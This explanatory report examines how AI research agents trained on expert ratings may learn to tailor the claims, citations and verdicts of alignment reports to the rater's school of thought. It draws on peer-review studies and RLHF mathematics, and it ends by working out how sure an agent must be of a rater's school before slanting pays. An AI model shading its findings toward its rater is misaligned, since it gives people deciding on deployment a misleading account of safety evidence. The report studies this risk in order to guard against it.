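# AI research agents that tailor their reports to the rater's school of thought

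## What tailoring to a rater's school means and why it matters in alignment research

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want and to check whether they do. AI agents now carry out part of this research. A research agent is a language model that can search the literature, write code, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. Developers improve it by scoring its work and adjusting the model to make high-scoring work more likely. A computer program can score some tasks, but others require a person to read the agent's report and judge it.

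A rater is the person who judges a report, or a model trained to imitate that person. Alignment researchers are the obvious people to rate alignment research, and they fall into schools, which are groups that share views on which problems, methods and kinds of evidence count. Tailoring means changing a report according to who will rate it, when the task and the data are the same. An agent rewarded by one school may learn to write what that school likes to read. This matters because people may rely on these reports to decide whether an AI system is safe to release, and a report whose conclusion comes from its reader's views adds little to what the reader already believed.

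### Why expert ratings enter the training

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because people can verify success and experts agree on the answer. Deciding what a research paper implies is fuzzy because it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they cannot say exactly how. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which the paper defines as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed".

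Many questions in alignment depend on judgement, because nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers instead study stand-ins, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity, and then judge what the results imply for the system they care about. Experts can agree on that judgement and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that they thought carried light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. That mistake did little harm, but in alignment, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

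Other alignment work does have a measurable score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception and compliance with harmful requests. Three to five public benchmarks covered each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if any benchmark failed to improve. On a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues contrast their setting with the hard-to-supervise one because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a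 fix works. That is mostly right, since nobody's opinion of the agent's conclusions affects the score. But people chose the benchmarks, and language models grade some of the answers, so a preference for one kind of evidence can enter before the agent starts.

The philosopher Carlsmith draws a similar boundary in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He thinks experiment-driven alignment research is about as easy to evaluate as physics or biology. He worries more about what he calls conceptual research, which includes threat models, overall strategies, and the arguments that combine many separate results into a case for safety. People can check this work at the time only by thinking and arguing about it. Developers can then fall back on expert ratings, since they can train directly on an evaluation once they have one. But Carlsmith also asks what would count as "top-human-expert alignment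 research according to who?" He cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, that people had spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano. Onlookers could not tell who was right, even though both men were arguing honestly.

In outline, training on ratings starts with experts scoring a sample of reports. Expert time is scarce, so developers use those scores to train a reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give a new report. The agent then writes many reports, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the agent's policy to make high-scoring reports more probable. The policy, written π(y | x, c), is the rule that gives each possible report y a probability, given the task and its data x and any cue c. A cue is anything the agent can see that carries information about the rater's school. This process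 does not separate the part of a score that reflects sound reasoning from the part that reflects the rater's taste.

Developers of research agents already collect similar expert judgements. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), people who had doctorates or were working towards them were paid £150 per task to rank agents' attempts to reproduce a published result. The researchers wanted to know whether their rubric-based judge captured human research taste, and they told participants to follow their own best judgement. Those participants could compare each attempt with the original figure, but a rater deciding whether a safety method will hold for future models has no such reference.

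Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on approval can work for these tasks at all. Approval does not show correctness, and an agent optimised for it will make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also worry about how mistakes add up. If ten papers each suggest that a new model is safe, but all rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave, anyone who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. Tailoring could produce the same effect, since ten reports written for one school's raters would agree partly because they had the same audience.

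### What the schools disagree about

Researchers disagree about what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) describes three ideals. Under the first, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users want. Under the second, a system is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen harmful social trends. The third concerns future systems that might pursue their own goals against human interests and hide those goals until nobody can stop them.

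These ideals can conflict over a single piece of work. If a method makes a language model state fewer falsehoods, a researcher who studies misinformation will count it as progress. A researcher who fears a takeover may object unless safeguards come with it, because the method also makes the system more capable, and a model that better understands its own situation can deceive its overseers more effectively. Neither researcher is being careless. Jha and colleagues note that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so those who set the danger aside must find it implausible, which is a disagreement about facts. They also cite a 2025 analysis by Roytburg and Miller, which found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly cited their own community. They recommend separate reviewer pools for the different areas, which would give each paper better-informed reviewers but would also sort the ratings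 by school.

A narrower dispute divides researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. The essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of understanding networks fully. It argues that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what a model is doing, and that the field keeps finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of parts of networks. A team at Google DeepMind has moved away from this goal. In *a pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team argues that researchers easily fool themselves and should test each idea on a proxy task, an objective task that gives empirical feedback and tracks the real goal. As a warning, it cites its own work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's activity into readable parts. The team had expected them to yield detectors that held up better on unfamiliar data,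 but they mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of course, Nanda (2025) adds that Anthropic researchers used a simple adjustment to a Claude model's internal activity to deal with its awareness of being tested, and that this worked better than more complex techniques.

Researchers also disagree about whether results on today's models bear on much stronger ones. The doubters have several arguments, which Carlsmith collects and answers:

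- Nobody can safely run the test that matters most, which is to give a superintelligent system a real chance to take over and see whether it does. Carlsmith replies that people predict unseen cases from experience all the time. He is confident that his acquaintance Bob will not stab him, without first handing Bob a knife.
- New capabilities bring new problems that weaker models never showed. He agrees, but expects that researchers could study the stronger systems too, provided those systems cannot take over at once.
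- A capable system might manipulate the tests, or training against a detected fault might only hide it. He takes both seriously and denies that either always happens.

Some doubters hold the broader view that we need to understand a superintelligence as deeply as engineers understand rockets. Commenters on the Google DeepMind post are divided in the same way. One complains that much of the field has settled for marginal gains and given up on a fundamental science of intelligence. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from marginal gains. Even people who agree about present systems can disagree about the outlook. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", while *Alignment is not solved* has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable".

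Surveys confirm that opinion clusters, though they do not map these schools. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI experts, who split into those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Because the survey covered AI experts in general, the split is weak evidence of how alignment specialists divide. *Expert Survey* (2025) is more relevant because it covers priorities in AI reliability and security research. Its respondents disagreed most about work on building safety mechanisms and less about work on evaluating risks. They were also divided on several foundational topics, especially on how tractable the work is. Individual researchers often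 mix views from several camps, so "school" should not be taken to mean a fixed group of people.

### Tailoring and ordinary adaptation

Tailoring is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers toward what a user appears to believe or want. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with the plainest case, in which a model drops a correct factual answer in favour of the user's error. Only 16 dealt with the subtler case, in which a model favours the user's side of a disputed question through framing, hedging, selective evidence or omission. Tailored research reports would mostly fall into this second group. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in outputs and assume nothing about intent. The same approach suits tailoring, because an agent's reports can favour the rater's school without the agent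 planning to mislead anyone.

An agent should adapt its report to the reader, as good writers do. It may define a statistical term for a rater who doesn't work with it, or put the experiment closest to the rater's field first. The agent is tailoring if the report's claims, or the confidence in them, change to suit the rater. Let k(y) be the claims in report y, each with its stated confidence. Adaptation changes y but not k(y), whereas tailoring makes k(y) vary with the cue c while the task and data x stay fixed.

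The test applies to three things an agent can change:

- **Language.** One school may write "activations" where another writes "internal states", and a swap between the two is harmless. But "the probe detects deceptive intent" is a stronger claim than "the probe separates honest from deceptive transcripts".
- **Citations.** An extra introductory reference helps a newcomer. If the agent cites a failed replication for one rater and drops it for another, the two readers will come away with different degrees of confidence.
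- **Conclusions.** The agent may change its verdict, the statement of whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, even though every estimate in the report stays the same.

Emphasis is the hard case because the order of two true sentences can change what a reader believes. Experts also find such judgements difficult. The 106 researchers Ye and colleagues surveyed broadly agreed that selective framing in favour of a user's position is sycophantic, but disagreed about whether softened feedback and a deferential tone are.

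A rater's opinion can be evidence. If experienced researchers doubt a method, an agent may reasonably become less confident in it. The agent should then express that lower confidence in every copy of the report, because the researchers' doubts exist no matter who reads it.

### An example: the deception probe

Suppose an agent is evaluating a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is being deceptive. The probe works well on familiar scenarios but poorly on new ones. Raters from School A trust measurements of model internals, while raters from School B doubt that results on current models carry over to stronger ones.

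The schools and their scores are invented, but the finding has real counterparts. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes reached a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on data like their training set. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive sample higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On two new datasets combined, the best probe scored 0.722. Most of the drop came from one of them, a set of role-playing scenarios where deception lay in the content of the answer, whereas in the training data it depended on the preceding instructions.

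An honest researcher could take either school's view of this. A member of school A can see a fault with a known fix. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes similar failures to narrow training data. After he trained his probes on more varied styles of text, they reached average scores of about 0.98 on unfamiliar styles. A member of school B can answer that such a fix covers only the variations somebody thought to include, and that nobody can yet include examples from a stronger model.

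The agent can write three reports from the same measurements. Raters score them out of ten.

| Report | Verdict | Score from A raters | Score from B raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Useful on familiar scenarios, unreliable on new ones, untested on stronger models | 6 | 6 |
| A-leaning | The probe works, and broader training data should fix the weak cases | 8 | 3 |
| B-leaning | The probe fails where it matters, and its successes tell us little about stronger models | 3 | 8 |

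The scores assume that raters rate work more highly when it shares their school's outlook. An agent that knows its rater's school gains two points by favoring that school's outlook and loses three by favoring a different one. A reader who checked the numbers in any of the three reports would find no mistake.

Nobody appears to have measured such scores. Repeated searches up to October 2026 found no published experiment that trains research agents on raters from rival alignment schools, or that compares the reports such agents write for each. The evidence has to come from related cases. For example, in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), AI data analysts' conclusions shifted when their instructions hinted at the expected answer. But these experiments had no rater to please and did not train the agents on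 ratings.

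## Why ratings from one school reward tailoring

The deception-probe example rests on the assumption that experts favour their own school. If they do, training that moves an agent toward high scores also moves it toward the conclusions its raters like. Nobody appears to have tested this assumption on alignment researchers. The closest substitute is peer review, where referees also read and score finished research. Social scientists have studied those scores since the 1970s.

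### Do experts favour their own school?

In the most direct experiment, *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a made-up manuscript to 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, a journal that championed behaviourist psychology. Critics of behaviourism had argued that rewarding a child for an activity can reduce the child's own interest in it, which behaviourists almost unanimously denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods. One group then saw data in which rewards had not reduced children's interest. A second group saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that the data supported the critics. Another group saw no results.

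Sixty-seven referees replied. These are their average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 6:

| What the referees rated | Data favoured behaviourism | Data favoured its critics | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Presentation of the data | 4.3 | 2.6 | – |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to the editor | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

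The difference between favourable and unfavourable data was statistically significant in every row except relevance. It was significant for methods even though the methods were word for word the same.

A mistake in the manuscript shows how this may have happened. The text described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the referees who read welcome results (3 of 12) pointed this out, compared with 71.4% of those who read unwelcome ones (10 of 14). Referees seem to have checked the paper more carefully when they disliked its results. An agent whose report agrees with its rater could therefore gain both the rater's approval and a less careful check for errors.

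The study has weaknesses. The groups were small, and the five groups' ratings of the methods did not differ reliably overall. Mahoney inferred each referee's school from the journal and recruited nobody from the opposing side, so he could not show that critics of behaviourism would have reversed the scores. Referees may also simply prefer positive results. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), covers a randomised trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers favoured the positive version, rated its methods higher and found more errors in the other version. This is much the same pattern, although no rival schools were involved. A preference for positive results probably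 explains part of the 1977 result, though not obviously all of it, because the unwelcome data in that study showed a clear effect in the opposite direction rather than no effect.

Another of Mahoney's findings bears more directly on tailoring and goes against the assumption. Two further groups of referees read ambiguous data, followed by a discussion that interpreted the data as either supporting or contradicting behaviourism. The slant of the discussion made no reliable difference. The pro-behaviourist version averaged 0.5 on the recommendation, slightly worse than the anti-behaviourist version's 1.4. The three probe reports in the example resemble these manuscripts because they share the same measurements but reach different verdicts. However, the groups had only 13 and 14 members, and referees rejected the ambiguous papers so consistently that a favourable discussion had little chance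 to help. Even so, there is better evidence that experts reward data that support their views than that they reward a favourable interpretation of the same data. An agent has some control over the data it reports as well as the interpretation, because it chooses which analyses to run.

The sociologists Travis and Collins observed the same preference in grant committees. In 1991 they used the term "cognitive particularism" for favouring work from one's own school of thought, as opposed to favouring friends or one's own university. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) retells some of what they saw in committees that evaluated physics grants. One member dismissed a set of referees as "a club". Another asked for extra reports because the original referees all belonged to "a mutual admiration society". These committees knew the camps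 and could discount a referee's enthusiasm, but a reward model trained on the raw scores would not make that adjustment.

Teplitskiy and colleagues then measured the preference in reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks referees to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is novel or important. The researchers counted how many co-authorship steps separated each referee from a manuscript's authors. A referee who had published with one of the authors was one step away, a co-author's co-author was two, and everyone else was three or more. Scores were about 0.11 points higher for each step closer, on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept).

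Referees two steps away in the network were also more generous than those further off, though neither group had much to gain. Helping friends can't alone explain this, because that bonus should stop at direct collaborators. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that people who are close in the network tend to share views on contested methods. One dispute they mention is whether findings in mice carry over to humans, which is similar to the dispute over whether results on today's models carry over to stronger ones.

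The study could not measure the quality of the manuscripts, so we can't tell whether close referees were too generous or distant ones too harsh. Close referees may also know the subject better. The same paper cites Laband and Piette, who found that economics articles by authors with ties to the journal's editor later collected about four more citations on average. A rater from School A may likewise understand an A-leaning report better than an outsider does. But this is a weaker defence of both schools' ratings when each school prefers a different reading of the same numbers.

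There is also evidence that fields share more standards than dividing researchers into schools would suggest. Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) found in *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review* that engineers and life scientists valued the same criteria, chiefly novelty and accuracy. But people who share a criterion can still disagree about whether a paper meets it. The *PLOS ONE* referees judged only validity, and their agreement was 0.19, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

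Experts seem more likely than not to favour their own school, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. That size matters a good deal, as the next step shows.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose that a rater's score for a report y is its quality plus a bonus for agreeing with the rater's school:

r(y) = q(y) + b(y)

The bonus b(y) is negative if the report leans toward the other school. The invented scores fit this pattern if quality means the average score across the two schools. The balanced report has a quality of 6 and no bonus. Each leaning report has a quality of 5.5 and a bonus of +2.5 from its own school and −2.5 from the other, which gives the scores of 8 and 3. Leaning toward the rater's school lowers quality by half a point but adds a bonus of 2.5, so the rating rises from 6 to 8.

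Single ratings are also noisy. Mahoney's referees expected their agreement on methods to be about 0.7, but it was 0.03. This noise offers limited protection against tailoring, because a reward model learns from many ratings. Random differences between raters cancel out over a large sample, but a bonus that all the raters share remains.

Training usually does not chase the score without limit. A common objective maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π0:

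maximise E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π0)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number β sets the strength of the training, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker. At the optimum, no shift of probability from one report to another can improve the total. This requires r(y) − (1/β) · log(π(y)/π0(y)) to have the same value for every report, and solving for π gives

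π(y) = π0(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies the starting probability of each report by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

In the example, with β = 1, equal starting probabilities and a rater the agent knows is from School A, the three factors are e⁸ ≈ 2,981 for the A-leaning report, e⁶ ≈ 403 for the balanced one and e³ ≈ 20 for the B-leaning one. After training, the agent writes the A-leaning report about 88% of the time and the balanced one about 12%. The A-leaning share would be 41% with gentler training at β = 0.1, and 98% at β = 2.

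The invented bonus is generous, though. In the example, the two schools differ by five points out of ten on a leaning report. Mahoney's referees separated friendly from unfriendly data by 1.4 points out of 6 in their recommendations, which is about 2.3 on a ten-point scale. In the *PLOS ONE* data, the two steps between a co-author and a distant referee add up to about 0.22 points on a scale three points wide, or about 0.7 out of ten. If everything else in the example stays the same, these smaller gaps change the result considerably:

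| Gap between the schools on a leaning report | A-leaning | Balanced | B-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (invented example) | 88% | 12% | under 1% |
| 2.3 (behaviourist referees) | 62% | 32% | 6% |
| 0.7 (*PLOS ONE* referees) | 38% | 44% | 18% |

In the last row the balanced report does best, because half a point of lost quality outweighs a bonus of less than 0.4. The A-leaning share still rises from a third to 38%, because the B-leaning share falls. The *PLOS ONE* figure probably understates the real difference between schools, since many referees who are distant in the network do not belong to a rival school. Still, bias leads to tailoring only if the bonus exceeds what the agent loses in quality, and raters who reliably penalize one-sided reports can make the balanced one the best choice.

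The result also depends on how often the starting model writes balanced reports. If it wrote the balanced report 98% of the time and each leaning report 1% of the time, training at β = 1 would raise the A-leaning share only to 7%. Harder training, at β = 2, would raise it to 36%.

The starting model may also favour the rater's opinion before any preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training on multiple-choice questions. Every base model (one not yet trained on instructions or preferences) shifted its answers toward a claim in the prompt. The base models also gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but appeared in every later version. If these results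 carry over to reports, an agent whose task description includes the rater's opinion may lean toward it before any rater has scored its work, and preference training would then add to that tendency.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out exactly when training on ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) makes a model more agreeable. Their result covers any yes-or-no property of a response, including whether it leans toward School A. Training makes A-leaning reports more common if, and only if, the average of exp(βr) is higher over the starting model's A-leaning reports than over its other reports.

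In the example, the two averages are 2,981 and about 212, so the condition holds easily. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model writes A-leaning reports. If it almost always or almost never does, training changes that rate only slightly.

Because the condition uses exponentials, a few very high scores can decide it. Suppose that nine in ten A-leaning reports score 4 and the tenth scores 9, while every other report scores 6. The A-leaning reports are worse on average, at 4.5. With weak training (β = 0.1) they become rarer. At β = 1 they become more common, because the exponential gives the 9s enough weight to make up for the 4s. A developer who checked only the average scores would expect them to become rarer in both cases.

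Shapira and colleagues also trace the problem to the raters. Reward models often learn from raters' choices between two responses. Suppose we calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair of an agreeing and a disagreeing response, then average over the pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model can reproduce the raters' preferences, it will score agreement higher on average. The average can have the opposite sign from most of the pairs. For example, if raters chose the agreeing report 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the average would be slightly negative. Raters who very strongly reject a few blatant cases of flattery could therefore offset a mild general preference for it.

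A developer can get the same effect without training by asking for several drafts and keeping the one with the best predicted score. In the example, where a third of the drafts lean toward A, the best of four would lean toward A 80% of the time, and the best of eight would do so 96% of the time.

The paper's experiments are about facts, not schools of thought. Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken suggestion to each, and produced 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. They then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of N answers, sycophancy rose with N on those prompts and fell on the rest.

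So on most prompts the reward favoured the correction. That is encouraging for factual questions, where a rater can know the answer or look it up, but a rater can't look up the answer to a dispute between schools. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters may prefer responses that match their own beliefs, and that this bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response. This closely matches the alignment case, in which a researcher commissions a report on a question they already have a view on.

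The same mathematics gives a correction, in which the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every agreeing response, just enough to stop agreement from rising above its starting level. In the example, deducting about 2.6 points returns the A-leaning share to one third and raises the balanced report's share to about 63%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the trained model as little as possible, but they do not test it in training. It also needs a detector that recognises agreement, and they warn that selective framing makes agreement hard to detect. For a research report, somebody would have to decide what counts as leaning toward School A, and the schools might well disagree about that.

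### How much agreement pressure ordinary ratings carry

The amplification result does not measure how strongly real ratings favour agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, found that ratings favoured agreement weakly in three public datasets of human preferences. They used a language model to grade how far each response endorsed the user's claim. Their measure was the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one.

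The resulting margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to capture different values. In all three datasets, the most common result was a tie. Much of the margin came from cases where agreement was right. For valid factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

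Contested claims are the closest match to a dispute between schools, since the label covers claims with substantive evidence or expert disagreement on both sides. The margins were 9.8, 7.8 and 1.1 points for contested factual claims, and 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 for contested moral or interpersonal claims. All six favour agreement, so some pressure to agree remains when the answer is open, but they are far smaller than the gap in the invented example. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment.

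Bhattacharjee and colleagues take this as evidence against the simple story that people like flattery and models learn to supply it. They think the result depends on who rates, what they see and what they are asked to judge. I expect the same is true of alignment experts, though no dataset includes them. A researcher who has defended a method for ten years has more at stake than a crowdworker comparing two answers about a recipe, but may also be better at noticing when a report panders to that method. We can't tell from these data which matters more.

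The same study tested whether a language model acting as the judge can introduce the pressure by itself. The researchers chose values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they wrote one scoring rubric that emphasised it and another that played it down. After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model trained on rubrics that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on rubrics that played them down. Randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. A rubric written by one school could work similarly. For example, if it gives marks for "engages with internal mechanisms", it favours that school's kind of evidence even when the judge has no opinion of its own.

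### Yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast analyzed this problem in "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993). In his model, a manager pays a worker to find something out but cannot check the answer, and can only compare the worker's report with his or her own impression. If pay depends on how well the two match, a worker who has some idea of the manager's impression will slant the report toward it. The firm faces a trade-off, because stronger incentives make the worker try harder but also conform more.

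A simple version of the model shows why the worker becomes dishonest. Suppose the worker loses pay in proportion to the squared distance between the report and the manager's impression. The worker then does best by reporting their best guess of that impression. If the manager's errors are random and the worker knows nothing else about what the manager thinks, this is also their best guess of the truth, so they report honestly. Once the worker picks up a hint about the manager's opinion, the two guesses differ, and an honest report no longer maximizes the worker's expected pay.

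This suggests that hiding the rater's opinion should restore honesty, but only if raters make independent random errors. Raters from a single school share some of their errors, so an agent that has learned from thousands of ratings from school A can predict those errors without knowing anything about the individual rater. It will then lean toward A in every report, whoever reads it. Strictly speaking, this is a fixed slant rather than tailoring. The agent can only tailor if raters differ and something, such as the wording of the task, reveals which kind of rater it has.

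The analogy is limited because Prendergast's worker understands the incentive and acts on it, whereas a trained agent can end up with the same slant without understanding the incentive.

### TIGER: training on one researcher's taste

In *TIGER*, the closest experiment to the whole process, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to propose research ideas that suit a particular researcher. They collected 400 real requests for ideas and had five language models answer each one. Two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then scored all 2,000 ideas. The researchers gave each idea an overall mark from −2 to 2, while the models gave it seven marks, each out of 100, for qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

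The team trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores for 320 of the requests. They then used the other 80 requests to check how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as each rater. Chance agreement would be roughly 50%.

| Reward model trained on the scores of | Accuracy for Terra | For Gemini | For Haiku | For PhD 1 | For PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | **77.4%** | 83.6% | 82.7% | 67.1% | 62.0% |
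| Gemini | 76.0% | **91.9%** | 90.7% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Haiku | 76.8% | 91.3% | **91.7%** | 54.4% | 45.8% |
| PhD 1 | 67.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% | **76.6%** | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 59.9% | 60.3% | 60.0% | 74.7% | **80.0%** |

Each rater's own reward model predicted that rater best, but some of the leads are too small to take seriously. Haiku's reward model predicted Terra's ratings almost as well as Terra's own did, and Gu and colleagues chose which version of each reward model to keep based on accuracy on these same 80 requests. Other leads are solid, such as the one on Haiku's ratings, where Haiku's reward model beat Terra's by 9 points (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 12.5).

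The raters in the table form two groups, the PhD researchers and the language models. A reward model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicts the other's with about 75% accuracy, while the reward models trained on language-model ratings predict PhD 2's with between 46% and 62% accuracy. These groups look rather like two schools, in which a rater is a decent stand-in only for others in the same school. But part of the divide comes from the set-up. The language models scored separate criteria while the humans gave one overall mark, and only the reward models trained on language-model ratings received the literature review.

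Next, the team used each reward model to train a small model with 8 billion parameters. This model wrote eight ideas for each request, and training favoured those that scored above the rest of the group. Before the reward model scored an idea, a separate model rewrote it in plain, neutral language so that persuasive wording would not affect the score. A quality judge also deducted up to one point each for weaknesses in faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. Bad formatting and excessive length also lowered the score.

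The training used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the formula above describes it only loosely. The quality deductions partly limited that movement instead. The predicted taste scores, out of 7, rose from 4.00 to 4.57 for Terra, from 3.75 to 4.85 for Gemini and from 3.64 to 4.77 for Haiku.

Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, so the model's own scores are weak evidence. Gu and colleagues therefore asked the original raters to choose between the new ideas and ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, without knowing which was which. Terra preferred the ideas from the model trained for it in 46 of 76 pairs, Gemini in 52 and Haiku in 43. PhD 1 preferred them in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. The human results could be due to chance. None of these comparisons isolates taste, because raters might also prefer ideas from a model that had simply become better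 at proposing them.

In a more informative comparison, each language-model rater chose, for 30 requests, between an idea from the model trained on its own taste and one from a model trained on another rater's. The raters preferred their own model's idea in 128 of 180 choices (71%), and in a majority of choices in all six pairings. Gemini showed the strongest preference, choosing its own model's idea over that of Terra's model in 29 of 30 cases. All the ideas had first gone through the neutral rewriter. If it removed the differences in style, the raters were responding to content, and removing a school's vocabulary from a report would not remove the tailoring. The team did not run this comparison for the two PhD researchers, the most relevant case.

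Finally, they removed one part of the training at a time and asked Terra to compare the results with the full version:

- Without the taste reward, Terra preferred the full version in 51 of 76 pairs (67%). Training on quality alone did not produce what this rater liked best.
- Without the neutral rewriting, Terra preferred the full version in 45 of 76 pairs (59%), a small difference that could be chance.
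- Without the quality deductions, Terra preferred the full version in 69 of 76 pairs (91%). A model trained on little except Terra's predicted taste wrote ideas that Terra itself disliked.

The last result is partly reassuring, because an agent that optimizes too hard for an imperfect imitation of a rater ends up scoring well with the imitation without pleasing the person. But the quality checks that fix this also make tailoring more effective. Once they had blocked the cruder shortcuts, the taste reward produced ideas that the real rater wanted. None of the checks would catch a tailored verdict in the probe example. The faithfulness check tests for invented results and misdescribed literature, and the A-leaning report contains neither.

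TIGER shows that training can learn an individual rater's taste from a fixed set of scores and steer a model toward it. It does not show that this makes conclusions false, because research ideas have no conclusions. There is nothing wrong with proposing interpretability projects to someone who likes interpretability. The harm would come from applying the same method to reports of what an experiment found, which Gu and colleagues did not try.

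A developer could try to avoid one person's taste by learning from a whole field. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The larger of their two main models was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training, and the team then used such models to reward another model for proposing ideas. No single rater's quirks can dominate citation data, but a large school can, because it produces more papers and therefore more citations. If alignment researchers mostly cite their own community, as the study of AI ethics and AI safety papers suggests, a model trained on citations would tend to learn the taste of whichever school publishes most.

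## How an agent can work out who is rating it

The calculations so far are for an agent that knows which school its rater belongs to. Often an agent will have only hints, such as a phrase in the task description that one school uses and the other avoids. Hints can be enough, because leaning toward a school only has to raise the agent's ratings on average.

### How sure the agent has to be

In the deception-probe example, the A-leaning report scores 8 from an A rater and 3 from a B rater, while the balanced report scores 6 from both. Let p be the probability that the rater belongs to School A. The A-leaning report's expected score is then

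8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p

which is greater than 6 when p is above 0.6. If the pool is split evenly between the schools and the agent has no cue, it does better with the balanced report, because leaning earns only 5.5 on average. Now suppose it sees a cue that points to the right school 75% of the time. When the cue points to A, the A-leaning report has an expected score of 6.75, against 6 for the balanced one. So a cue that is wrong one time in four is good enough.

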